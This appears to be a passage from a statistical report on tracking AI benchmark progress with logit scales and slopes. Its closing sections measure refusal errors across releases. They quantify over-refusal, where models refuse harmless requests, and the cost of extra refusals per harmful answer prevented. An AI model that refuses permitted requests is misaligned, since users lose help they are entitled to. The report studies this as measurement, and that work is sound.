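User style may not cause the differences in difficulty either. The developers wrote each of their 25 scenarios in only ten of the 24 styles and later discarded some of the results, so a style can look hard because it was paired with hard scenarios. This weakens the claim that difficult users cause the loss, but it doesn't invalidate the test for parallel lines, which only needs groups of items that differ in difficulty.

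Across styles, the results are compatible with parallel lines but also with moderate differences in slope. For all turns together, the data could distinguish a model with the typical standard error from the average only if its slope were below about 0.5 or above about 1.5. Fitting the counts directly, with an effect for each scored turn, would remove the distortion from cells without successes. Estimating each slope precisely would also require more conversations per style.

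### The same models across conversation stages

The developers repeated the analysis with the three types of turn as difficulty levels. Each cell then has about 200 attempts, so the results are much less noisy. The average logit is 0.13 on early turns, −0.53 on middle turns and −2.22 on closing turns.

From middle to closing turns, the models' slopes range from −0.04 to 1.83, with a standard deviation of 0.45. From early to middle turns, they range from −0.51 to 2.34, with a standard deviation of 0.72. The early-to-middle slopes are therefore more spread out by the paper's own figures, although it calls them tighter. Early and middle turns are 0.66 logits apart on average, compared with 1.69 for middle and closing turns, so the same error in a logit changes the early-to-middle slope about two and a half times as much.

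Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, and the much stronger Kimi-K2.6 differ most in how their pass rates change between middle and closing turns. Qwen passes 6.5 percent of middle turns and 6.8 percent of closing turns, while Kimi falls from 64.4 to 7.4 percent, a drop of 3.1 logits. The interaction, which is the difference between the two models' changes, is about 3.2 logits (standard error 0.5, own calculation), far too large to be chance.

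Lines also cross among the strongest models. On early turns, Qwen3.5-397B leads GPT-5.5 by 0.20 logits, with a pass rate of 72.9 percent against 68.7. On closing turns, GPT-5.5 leads by 1.06 logits, with 37.2 percent against 17.0. The gap shifts by 1.27 logits toward GPT-5.5 between early and closing turns, with a standard error of 0.33 (own calculation).

Some of this difference may come from the judge. GPT-5.4, from the same developer as GPT-5.5, wrote the scoring criteria and graded the answers. When two other models graded a sample of 50 conversations, GPT-5.5's lead over the runner-up on closing turns shrank from 25.5 points to 8.2 with Claude Opus 4.7 as judge and to 5.0 with Kimi-K2.6. These points include half credit for partial passes. The ranking is more secure than the size of the gap, because GPT-5.5 still came first under every judge and closing turns remained the hardest type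 for every model tested.

*ProactBench* concludes that closing turns differ from the others in kind, not just in difficulty. Volunteering advice after the user has said goodbye is a different task from combining details into an answer, and a developer can improve a model at one without improving it at the other. Equal slopes are more plausible when the levels contain the same kind of task at different difficulties.

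### BRIDGE: slopes for individual tasks

In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) tested whether a two-parameter model describes task difficulty better than the logit of a plain success rate. They judged each method by how well it predicted the time a person needs for a task. They combined results on 170 tasks from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, with results from four other benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified (software bugs), MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions), GDPval (professional work) and Cybench (hacking challenges). Only 51 percent of the possible pairs of model and task had a result.

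The simpler method converts the share of models that solved a task to a logit. As printed, its formula gives higher values to easier tasks, but the sign doesn't affect the predictions, because the next step fits a line relating these values to the logarithm of human time. Liu and colleagues fitted that line on the METR tasks for both methods and used it to predict times on other benchmarks.

On the METR tasks, the two-parameter difficulties accounted for 81 percent of the variation in the logarithm of human time. Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time. On Cybench, 92.3 percent of the predicted times were between half and twice the recorded time, although the R² was only 0.45. Times predicted from the logit of the success rate were much too short on Cybench and also too short on SWE-bench Verified.

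This result does not show that tasks have unequal slopes, because the two-parameter model, unlike the plain success rate, also accounts for which AI models attempted each task. Suppose two tasks both have a difficulty of 1 and a slope of 1, but only models with an ability of 2 attempt the first and only models with an ability of 0 attempt the second. The success rates are 73 and 27 percent, so their logits differ by 2 although the tasks are equally hard. With half the results missing, this effect could cause large errors. If stronger models made most of the attempts on the newer benchmarks, it would also explain why the predicted times were too short. Liu and colleagues attribute the errors on Cybench to differences in the models' capability. To isolate the benefit of unequal slopes, they would have needed to fit a Rasch model, which accounts for ability but gives every task the same slope.

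The fitted curves give more direct evidence: success falls more steeply with estimated human time on the METR and SWE-bench tasks than on MLE-bench and GDPval, which Liu and colleagues link to higher slopes for the first two. The cause could be the tasks or the scoring. On GDPval, for example, another language model judged the answers, and random errors by a judge would flatten the curve.

The slopes matter most at success rates other than 50 percent. At 50 percent, the logit is zero, so ability equals difficulty whatever the slope. For an 80 percent success rate, the logit must be ln 4, or 1.39, and the difficulty has to be

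ability − 1.39 / slope

Under BRIDGE's conversion to human time, raising a model's success rate from 50 to 80 percent requires tasks that are 3.1 times shorter if the slope is 1, 1.8 times shorter if it is 2, and almost ten times shorter if it is 0.5 (own calculations). A model that completes half of all two-hour tasks could therefore reach 80 percent at 68 minutes in a field with a slope of 2 and at 13 minutes in a field with a slope of 0.5. Liu and colleagues estimate that the best models of 2025 succeeded half the time on tasks of about one to two and a half hours, and 80 percent of the time mostly on tasks of less than an hour. They also estimate that the length at 50 percent doubled about every six months. This trend is close to METR's earlier results, but it depends very little on whether the slopes are right.

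Liu and colleagues checked how missing results affect their estimates by randomly deleting more of them. After they removed half the results, the re-estimated difficulties had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the original ones, and the abilities 0.99. They do not report the same check for the slopes. Also, the real gaps are not random, because evaluators tend to choose which models to run on which tasks.

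### Epoch's slopes for whole benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the statistical model behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. It applies the two-parameter model to entire benchmarks instead of single items. For a model with capability C and a benchmark with difficulty D and slope α,

logit(score) = α(C − D)

All models share a benchmark's slope, so in this equation their lines can fan out but never cross.

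Ho and colleagues interpret α as a measure of how widely the difficulty of a benchmark's tasks varies. A wide spread lowers the slope, as it does for any difficulty level that mixes easier and harder tasks. Epoch AI explains that a benchmark with a shallow curve can distinguish models over a wider range of capability than one with a steep curve, where models soon reach the top score.

The fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs, with at least four scores per model. Ho and colleagues minimised the squared errors in the scores, with a small penalty on extreme parameter values. Multiplying all slopes by a constant and dividing all capabilities and difficulties by it would leave the predictions unchanged, so they set the slope of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 1 and its difficulty to 0.

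The paper does not list the other slopes, but published index values give an idea of how much they differ. The index rescales the paper's capability scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. In the paper, these models are 0.68 to 0.84 capability units apart, depending on the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. WinoGrande, with a slope of 1 per unit, therefore gains about 0.034 to 0.042 logits per index point. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a blog post that uses Epoch's public code, gives an index value of 161.6 for a score of 50 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4 and 176 for 95 percent. That is 2.94 logits over 14.4 points, or 0.20 per point. FrontierMath Tier 4 is thus five to six times as steep as WinoGrande (own calculation).

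This ratio is rough because the two figures come from different versions of the data. Guessing also makes WinoGrande look flatter. Its questions have two options, so weak models score about 50 percent, but the paper's equation has no minimum score. Epoch's current index rescales scores to account for guessing, which should reduce the difference.

Slopes this different would make direct comparisons of logit gains misleading. Estimated capability rose by 0.56 units from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. The equation predicts that this increase would add 0.56 logits on WinoGrande but about 3 logits on a benchmark five to six times as steep. Dividing each gain by the benchmark's slope would correct for this, but only if the slopes are accurate and a single capability determines both scores.

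### Checks on the curve and on a single capability

Ho and colleagues also tried a clipped line in place of the logistic curve. It rises straight from 0 to 100 percent and is flat beyond those limits, so equal gains in capability produce equal gains in percentage points until the score reaches a limit. In cross-validation, which tests predictions on scores left out of the fit, the two were almost equally accurate, with an R² of 0.864 for the logistic curve and 0.868 for the clipped line. The typical error of both was about ten percentage points (own calculation from the mean squared errors). The logistic curve did slightly better on two other criteria in the paper.

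The near tie is not surprising, because the logistic curve is almost straight between about 20 and 80 percent. The curves differ mainly near the ends, where the fitting method is least sensitive. Predicting 2 percent when the true score is 1 percent is an error of only one percentage point, but 0.70 logits. The good overall fit is therefore little evidence about whether gains are equal in logits when scores are very low or very high.

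*A benchmark is a sensor* found that the logistic curve fits the benchmarks it examined fairly well. Its assumption of equal noise at all score levels did not hold near the ends, where scores varied less. Under that assumption, the uncertainty in a model's index value is 0.75 points for a score of 50 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4 and 4 points for 95 percent. The 4-point figure is probably too high, but scores do become less informative as the curve flattens.

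Ho and colleagues warn that the difficulty of the newest benchmarks is probably overestimated, because few models have scored well on them. The slope of a curve is also hard to estimate from scores near zero alone, because a low slope with a moderate difficulty can fit a handful of such scores about as well as a high slope with a slightly lower difficulty.

The assumption that each model has a single capability fails more clearly. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than the equation predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which tests models on images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues regard this as weak evidence that developers specialise. Changing a benchmark's slope can't correct such errors, because it changes the size of the gap between two models but not which one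 is ahead.

*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, replaces the single capability with four: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests. Each benchmark has its own weight for each capability, so one model can lead on science while another leads on practical tasks. The four-capability model predicted held-out scores much better than the single-capability model did, by about 1,000 ± 33 on the measure its developers used.

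That comparison probably overstates how much AI models differ from one another, because the data also include human test-takers. Most people do very well on abstract puzzles and score close to chance on difficult science questions, while many AI models show the opposite pattern, so a single scale fits the combined group badly. The data also cover only 6 percent of test-taker and benchmark pairs. Without extra assumptions, repeated fits produced different sets of abilities. The developers had to assume, for instance, that experts are at least as good as average people at everything and that new releases usually improve on old ones. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups and 18 older or small AI models differently on practical tasks.

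## How is success tracked from one release to the next?

An evaluator gives each release the same test, converts the results at each difficulty level to logits, and fits a trend across the releases. If the same trend fits every level, progress is equally fast on easy and hard tasks. Published results suggest that these trends are fairly predictable for averages over many tasks but much less so for single tasks. They also suggest that progress sped up around 2024 with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

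### Fitting a common trend

The simplest version gives each level its own starting point and all levels the same trend:

logit(p) = starting point of the level + trend × time

Time can be the number of years since the first release. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run every release on the same items, with the same grader and test setup, and count the successes in each cell.
2. Convert each cell to a logit and plot the logits against release date, with one line per level. The plot reveals sudden jumps and lines that flatten near a ceiling.
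3. Fit the common trend by logistic regression on the counts, so that cells with no successes or no failures don't distort it.
4. Fit the counts again with a separate trend for each level, and compare the two fits with the likelihood test used for interactions. The number of degrees of freedom is the number of levels minus one.

Suppose three releases, one year apart, have logits of −1.0, 0.2 and 1.0 on easy tasks and −3.0, −2.2 and −1.0 on hard ones. If all six estimates are equally precise, the best-fitting lines both rise by 1.0 logit a year and are 2.1 logits apart. The middle release is 0.13 logits above the easy line and 0.13 below the hard one.

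Real releases rarely fall on a straight line, and a release that beats the trend often does so at every level. Its cells are then not independent evidence about the trend. A safer test of equal trends gives each release its own ability:

logit(p) = ability of the release − difficulty of the level + extra trend of the level × time

The abilities account for any speeding up or slowing down shared by all levels. The analyst sets the extra trend to zero for one level, and the trends for the other levels show whether they are catching up with that level or falling behind it. With only two releases, this trend is the interaction divided by the time between them. More attempts would make the estimate of the interaction more precise, but they couldn't show whether it will recur at the next release.

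### What has to stay the same

Changes to the test can affect the success rate more than a real improvement in the model. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that GPT-5 solved 29 percent of the problems in FrontierMath's Tiers 1 to 3 in one attempt. Counting a problem as solved if the same model succeeded at least once in 32 attempts raised the figure to 46 percent, an increase of 0.73 on the logit scale (own calculation).

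Success rates also depend on how much computation a model may use. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI raised the FrontierMath token budget tenfold in November 2025 because models kept hitting the limit, and reran a selection of recent models. Rerunning older models is the right remedy, because otherwise gains from the larger budget would look like progress between releases. Token use also varies widely across the effort settings that developers offer. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model used 54.3 million output tokens at its highest effort setting and 10.3 million at its lowest, on a set of tests compiled by the benchmarking company.

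The harness, the software that connects a model to a test, can have an even larger effect. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 99.9 percent on a set of unfamiliar interactive environments when the harness preserved the model's reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations, and 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's standard harness. If these scores were success rates, they would be 6.4 logits apart (own calculation).

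An evaluator who can't keep the setup fixed should rerun at least one old release under the new conditions. The difference between that release's two results estimates the effect of the change, although a larger token budget may help a newer release more than an older one.

### FrontierMath's two levels

FrontierMath suits the procedure well because Epoch AI runs it at two difficulty levels with the same prompt and limits. Tiers 1 to 3 make up the base set, and Tier 4 contains the hardest problems. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours.

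Epoch AI tested both models in the next table on the first version of the benchmark. The Gemini 3 Pro results come from Epoch AI's page on that version, and the other model's results come from its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The counts and logits were calculated for this report from the published percentages.

| Level | Gemini 3 Pro | Logit | GPT-5.4 Pro | Logit | Gain in points | Gain in logits |
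|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 110 of 290 (38%) | −0.49 | 145 of 290 (50%) | 0.00 | 12 | 0.49 |
| Tier 4 | 9 of 48 (19%) | −1.47 | 18 of 48 (38%) | −0.51 | 19 | 0.96 |

GPT-5.4 Pro is clearly ahead overall, with a common gain, weighting each level by its precision, of 0.54 logits (standard error 0.16). The gain was 0.46 logits larger on Tier 4 than on Tiers 1 to 3, but this difference has a standard error of 0.50, so its 95 percent interval runs from about −0.5 to 1.4 (own calculations). The data are compatible with equal gains at both levels and also with a much larger gain on Tier 4. Nearly all the uncertainty about the difference comes from Tier 4, and the standard error would still be 0.48 even if Tiers 1 to 3 had unlimited problems.

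The setups differed. Some of Gemini's attempts failed because of connection errors, and after at least ten retries Epoch AI marked ten problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and three in Tier 4 as wrong. If Gemini had solved all 13, the interaction would shrink to 0.24 logits (own calculation). The two models also come from different developers, so the comparison describes leading models in general rather than one company's series.

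OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to all the problems in Tiers 1 to 3, 28 of the 48 in Tier 4, and most of the solutions. If this access had helped GPT-5.4 Pro, the model should have done worse on the material that Epoch AI withholds. In Tiers 1 to 3, it scored 42 percent on the withheld material and 52 percent on the rest. In Tier 4, it scored 55 percent on the withheld material and 25 percent on the rest. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. On the withheld material alone, Tier 4 would look easier than Tiers 1 to 3, which suggests that the 20 withheld Tier 4 problems are too few to establish much about that tier's difficulty.

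Faulty problems have a larger effect on the comparison. Epoch AI's error rates imply a ceiling on scores of 57 percent in Tiers 1 to 3 and 60 percent in Tier 4. With these ceilings, the adjusted gains are 1.28 and 1.30 logits, and the interaction almost disappears, although its standard error rises to 0.85 (own calculations). But the ceiling for Tiers 1 to 3 may be too low. By October 2025, models had collectively solved 57 percent of these problems at least once, so either no sound problem remained unsolved or models could pass some of the faulty ones. With a ceiling of 70 percent, the gain in Tiers 1 to 3 would be 0.75 logits and the interaction 0.55. Whether models seem to have improved faster on the hardest problems therefore depends on the choice of ceiling.

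Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath in June 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 123 repaired problems and five removals in the base set, and its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 12 repairs and seven removals at the harder level. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose across the board while rankings stayed broadly similar. Old and new scores can't be combined into one trend unless the older models are retested on the corrected version.

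The corrected version of Tier 4 can hardly measure further progress. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims 98 percent for its model, which matches 40 of the 41 private problems. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4* lists a top score of 100 percent from Epoch AI's September 2026 run of GPT-6.1 Sol. A perfect score on 41 problems is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 7 percent (own calculation), so the two results don't show that either model is better.

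A scale with more difficulty levels would allow a better test of equal trends only if each level had enough problems. Epoch AI sorted school mathematics competition problems from 2025 into eight levels, rated 2 to 9, mostly using scores from the evaluation project MathArena. Several models exceeded 95 percent on ratings 2 to 5. GPT-5 led at rating 6 with 69 percent, but that level had only four problems, with four attempts at each. Rating 9, where every model failed, had only three problems, including one Epoch AI added from 2024. A trend fitted to these levels would depend on a handful of problems in the middle, because results at the two ends only set bounds on the logits.

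### How the scale changes the story on ARC-AGI-2

Consider a sequence of four scores on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles:

| Score | Logit | Gain in points | Gain in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0% | −3.48 | | |
| 84.6% | 1.70 | 81.6 | 5.18 |
| 92.5% | 2.51 | 7.9 | 0.81 |
| 95.0% | 2.94 | 2.5 | 0.43 |

The last gain is one thirty-third of the first in percentage points, so progress seems to have stopped, but it is one twelfth of the first in logits. The last step added only 2.5 points, but it removed a third of the remaining failures, which is a useful improvement. On both scales, gains are smaller after the first step. Whether progress slowed depends on the release dates, because a large gain over a long period can be slower progress than a small gain over a short one.

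The last gain could also easily have arisen by chance. With 100 independent attempts per model, its standard error would be 0.60 logits, larger than the gain itself. The first gain is so large that noise doesn't matter, but a different harness or effort setting could account for part of it. The four numbers illustrate how converting to logits can change the way progress looks, but they would be evidence of a trend only if one evaluator had run all four models in the same way, or had measured the effect of any changes.

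### The 2022 dispute over predictability

A trend is most useful if it helps predict the next release. Alyssa Vance's 2022 blog post *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?* tested whether earlier gains predict later ones, using published results for several language models. For each task, Vance calculated the gain from a small model to a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Gopher, and from that version to the full 280-billion-parameter Gopher. If some tasks improve faster with scale than others, tasks with a large first gain should also have a large second one. Vance found no correlation between the two gains across BIG-Bench, a broad collection of language tasks, or across the subjects of MMLU.

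Gains up to Gopher also didn't predict gains from Gopher to its successor, Chinchilla. For three sizes of Google's PaLM, the gain from the smallest to the middle size accounted for 4 percent of the variation in the gain from the middle to the largest.

Several readers suggested using logits instead of percentages. Vance reran the Gopher comparison with logits and still found no correlation. For MMLU, where blind guessing scores 25 percent, Vance also subtracted a floor of 14 percent, the lowest score of any model on any task, before taking logits. The result was the same. This floor is lower than the guessing rate, so it only partly corrects for guessing. Most scores were far from 100 percent, so a ceiling effect was unlikely to explain the result.

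Other replies blamed noise, since many tasks had only about 100 questions. Vance answered that noise should produce a negative correlation, not a zero one. The middle model's score enters both gains with opposite signs. If it is too high by luck, the first gain looks too large and the second too small. In symbols,

covariance of observed gains = covariance of true gains − variance of the middle model's error

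If every task had the same true gain and all errors were equally large, the correlation would be −0.5 rather than zero. The correlation was negative in a comparison among the smallest Gopher models, probably because those models were close to guessing and the differences between their scores were mostly noise.

One reply drew the opposite conclusion from the same argument. If noise pushes the correlation below zero, a correlation of zero means something else is pushing it up, such as lasting differences in how fast tasks improve. Vance thought it unlikely that the two effects would cancel every time, but they need not cancel exactly, because with about 60 tasks chance alone can move a correlation by 0.25 in either direction. At 100 questions per task and scores near 50 percent, noise would hide lasting differences in trend that had a standard deviation of 0.2 logits per step (own calculations).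 Differences of that size would matter over several releases.

A zero correlation can also arise if tasks improve in sudden jumps at unpredictable model sizes. A task that has just jumped may have reached its limit, while one that hasn't moved may jump next. If tasks followed simple logistic curves, each would be a straight line on the logit scale. One reader worked out that lines with different slopes should produce a positive correlation. The logit result for Gopher is therefore evidence against every task following its own logistic curve from 0 to 100 percent, unless noise masked the pattern.

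PaLM's results remained in dispute. One reader wrote that they seemed positively correlated, especially in logits or error rates, but gave no figure. Another rescaled the scores to a range of about 13 to 95 percent before taking logits and found a little more predictive power, though still "confusingly low". Neither comment refutes Vance's claim, but together they make "exactly zero" too strong for PaLM.

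The most damaging objection was that the design has only one pair of successive steps between models, however many tasks it includes. Anything unusual about the middle model, including chance events in its training, affects all tasks at once. Splitting 60 tasks into thousands of questions would add points to the plot without adding another step.

### Forecasts from compute

Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) used a longer series of 36 model sizes from 11 model families, spanning five orders of magnitude in training compute (the number of calculations used for training). It first used each model's size and amount of training data to estimate its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. It then fitted an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid) relating benchmark scores to that loss. A sigmoid is a straight line on the logit scale once its floor and ceiling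 are accounted for, so this method is close to the trend procedure, with estimated loss in place of time.

To test the forecasts, Epoch AI hid the results of the largest models and predicted them from the smaller ones. Its predictions of aggregate BIG-Bench and MMLU scores across a tenfold increase in compute were off by six percentage points on average. An error of that size is serious near the top of the scale, though modest in the middle.

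Individual tasks were harder to predict, although forecasts still beat chance and a simple average for each task. The error was below 10 percent for over half the tasks but far larger for some. Forecasts also needed some known models to score above the guessing rate, because results near that rate contain little information about where scores will begin to rise.

According to Epoch AI, earlier analyses found no predictability because they compared only a few models. The longer series shows that task scores contain usable information about scale, but Vance's question was different. Because most tasks improve with scale, a forecast can get a task's score roughly right even if nobody can tell which tasks will improve faster than others.

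### When easy and hard questions move in opposite directions

Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, found cases where success did not keep rising with scale, as it would on a straight upward trend. They divided the 14,042 questions of MMLU into ten levels of difficulty and plotted the results of 56 language models against training compute. Performance on the hardest questions first fell with scale and then rose, while performance on the easiest rose, fell and then rose again. The overall score barely moved while one group was improving and the other was getting worse, then rose sharply when both began to improve. Wu and Lo saw similar patterns, to different degrees, on five tasks from BIG-Bench.

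They attribute the early fall on hard questions to misleading answers, which models learn to prefer before they learn the right ones. For example, one question asks how heat doesn't flow. Small models overlooked the "doesn't" and gave an average probability of 0.29 to the answer that would be right without it, and only 0.18 to the correct one.

Wu and Lo measured performance as the negative squared distance between 1 and the probability a model gave to the correct answer, so higher is better. This measure is not a logit, but changing scales would not turn a fall in one group's success rate into a rise, because any sensible transform preserves order. A single trend fitted to such data would average a fall and a rise, so it would describe neither accurately.

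Part of the pattern may come from how Wu and Lo sorted the questions. They ranked each question by its average result across all models below the point where overall scores take off, and then plotted those same results. The smallest models are nearly guessing and score about the same on most questions, so a question ends up in the hardest group mainly because somewhat larger models got it wrong. That alone would make the group's line dip after the smallest models. The example about heat suggests that some of the dips are real, but ranking the questions with a separate set of models would test this better.

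For leading models, the warning applies mainly to new tasks on which they still score near the guessing rate. A flat total score on these tasks may hide real change that splitting the items by difficulty could reveal.

### What newer evidence has changed

By 2026 there were enough releases to ask whether the trend had changed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon (the length of task a model completes half the time), an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks. It tested each curve's predictions against results that came after the data used to fit it, mainly over the following six months.

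A constant trend since 2023 fitted the first three measures poorly. Two lines fitted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. WeirdML showed no acceleration, perhaps because it allows models only five submissions and no outside tools, or because its data from before reasoning models cover only about a year.

These results support forecasting from trends over short periods, but a line fitted before reasoning models appeared would have underestimated later progress. An evaluator should check for a break before extending a trend. Epoch AI's mathematics index doesn't show whether progress sped up equally on easy and hard problems, because it combines all problems into one ability estimate per model. Comparing them would require a separate trend for each difficulty level.

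The three measures that accelerated cover mainly programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically and developers have focused their training. Models' relative strengths differ even between these two fields. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the capabilities index in September 2026. On the software engineering version it scored 164, behind Claude Fable 5.1 with 167. In most earlier generations too, Claude models had done better at software engineering than their general index values implied. A model family's relative strengths can therefore last for several releases, even when past gains on a task don't predict the next release's gain.

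## How are refusals and other failures compared between releases?

A model can make two kinds of refusal error. It can refuse a harmless request, which evaluators call over-refusal, or it can comply with a harmful one. A single refusal rate hides the difference, because a release that refuses more of everything makes fewer errors of one kind and more of the other. Evaluators therefore need two rates, one for harmful prompts and one for harmless prompts. On the logit scale, the two rates combine into two useful numbers:

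separation = logit(refusal rate on harmful prompts) − logit(refusal rate on harmless prompts)

readiness = average of the same two logits

Separation measures how well a release distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones, and readiness measures its overall tendency to refuse. The table gives both for two invented releases.

| | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Separation | Readiness |
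|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release A | 90% | 10% | 4.39 | 0 |
| Release B | 97% | 25% | 4.58 | 1.19 |

Release B complies with 3 percent of harmful prompts, down from 10 percent for release A, almost entirely because it is readier to refuse any prompt. If release A became 1.19 logits readier to refuse every prompt, but no better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, it would refuse 96.7 percent of harmful prompts and 26.7 percent of harmless ones, which is very close to release B's rates.

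The number of extra refusals per harmful answer prevented depends on the share of requests that are harmful. If one request in 100 is harmful, 10,000 requests include 100 harmful and 9,900 harmless ones. Switching from A to B then prevents 7 harmful answers and adds 1,485 refusals of harmless requests. That may be a good trade for a model that could help someone make a weapon, but a bad one for a homework assistant.

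### The link to signal detection theory

Psychologists have long separated the same two quantities in experiments where people must say whether a faint signal is present. In their signal detection theory, each prompt would produce an internal signal of harmfulness that varies by chance, and the model would refuse whenever the signal exceeds a threshold t. Suppose the signal follows a logistic distribution centred on s/2 for harmful prompts and on −s/2 for harmless ones. Then

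logit(refusal rate on harmful prompts) = s/2 − t

logit(refusal rate on harmless prompts) = −s/2 − t

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the separation, s. Averaging the two lines gives −t, so a lower threshold means the model refuses more readily.

The standard version of the theory uses normal distributions instead. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, apply it to refusals. If z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, H is the refusal rate on unsafe requests and F the rate on safe ones, their two measures are

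d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

The measure d′ corresponds to separation, and c corresponds to readiness with the sign reversed. Releases A and B both have a d′ of 2.56, so B's small gain in logits depends on the assumed curve and is not good evidence of better judgment.

Gupta and Tanwisuth used these measures to test the effect of a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. They wrote prompts with eight priorities, such as answering directly, refusing or asking for clarification, phrased each at three levels of explicitness, and ran 13 models on the same requests. The priority had a modest effect on d′, accounting for 8 percent of the variation left after the other factors, and a larger effect on c, at 29 percent. All 13 models were more ready to refuse under the refusal prompts than under the answering prompts. More explicit instructions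 also made the models more ready to refuse, but d′ barely changed across the three levels, at 2.36, 2.35 and 2.41.

The evidence is weaker for the leading models. Ten open-weight models responded to 850 requests under each prompt, but GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro responded to only 28 to 30 because of cost. The judge, a small Llama model, agreed with a human rater on only 69 percent of 105 responses from the leading models. The analysis also counts only outright refusals as refusals, so requests for clarification, which made up about a third of all responses, count as non-refusals.

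### Refusal drift

Refusal rates can change even when a model keeps its name. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) found GPT-4 less willing to answer sensitive questions in June 2023 than in March. In *RAW* (2026), refusal rates on the riskiest tenth of prompts rose between the March and November 2023 versions of GPT-4, then partly fell back in the January 2024 version. *RAW* uses conversations with real users, so changes in what people asked could explain some of the differences between versions.

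*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found far fewer refusals in newer GPT and Claude releases than in older ones, slightly fewer in Pixtral, and more in Qwen. It also notes that its harm scale puts refusals in the least harmful category, so a release can score better just by refusing more.

### Two error rates in Anthropic's system cards

A system card is a developer's published description of a new model's abilities and safety. Anthropic's cards are unusually useful here because they report both errors, usually with error bars, and include new results for some older models on the current prompts. For harmful prompts, they give the share of responses that did not help with the harm, which includes safe redirections as well as refusals. The separation calculated from these figures therefore compares two slightly different events, and the single-threshold account fits only loosely.

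Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reports tests of four models on two sets of prompts. The standard set has 6,000 human-written prompts, with versions in seven languages. The harder set is computer-generated, in English only, and has 70,000 harmful and 70,000 harmless prompts. The separation and readiness figures below are this report's own calculations from the published rates.

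| Model | Standard set: harmful prompts handled safely, harmless prompts refused | Separation | Readiness | Harder set: same two rates | Separation | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 98.70%, 0.26% | 10.3 | −0.8 | 98.62%, 6.01% | 7.0 | 0.8 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 97.95%, 0.09% | 10.9 | −1.6 | 98.40%, 8.50% | 6.5 | 0.9 |
| Opus 4.5 | 99.69%, 0.83% | 10.6 | 0.5 | 99.28%, 0.83% | 9.7 | 0.1 |
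| Opus 4.6 | 99.64%, 0.68% | 10.6 | 0.3 | 99.18%, 0.04% | 12.6 | −1.5 |

On the standard set, the four models differ mainly in readiness. Opus 4.5 gave harmful help about a seventh as often as Sonnet 4.5 but refused harmless requests nine times as often. The two models' separations are within 0.4 logits of each other, so results from the harmful prompts alone would wrongly suggest that Opus 4.5 was much better at recognising harm.

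From Opus 4.5 to 4.6, separation on the standard set changed by 0.05 logits (±0.23) and readiness by −0.18 (±0.12). These margins come from the published error bars and assume that all four rates are independent. They are probably too narrow for a claim about similar prompts beyond those tested. An error bar of 0.07 percentage points on a rate of 0.83 percent implies at least 17,000 independent attempts (own calculation), but there were only 6,000 prompts, so translations or repeated runs of the same prompts must have been counted as separate evidence.

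### When the test changes between cards

Rates from different model cards can't simply be joined into a series. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on the Opus 4.5 card, quotes 99.78 percent and 0.23 percent for that model. The Opus 4.6 card, published three months later, lists 99.69 and 0.83 percent for the same model. Separation fell by 1.6 logits and readiness rose by 0.5 (own calculation). Anthropic had added prompts in Hindi and a category on high-yield explosives to the test. This change moved both numbers more than the change from Opus 4.5 to 4.6 did.

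The set of harmful prompts used for testing changes between releases. *Section 8*, a set of notes on the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists a new category on illegal substances, a split of the mental-health category and a merger of two child-safety categories. Opus 4.6 handled 99.27 percent of harmful prompts safely on that version, down from 99.64 percent on the earlier one, so its failure rate doubled. Mythos Preview scored 97.84 percent. Without the new category, where Mythos Preview failed more than a quarter of the time, the two models would have scored about the same.

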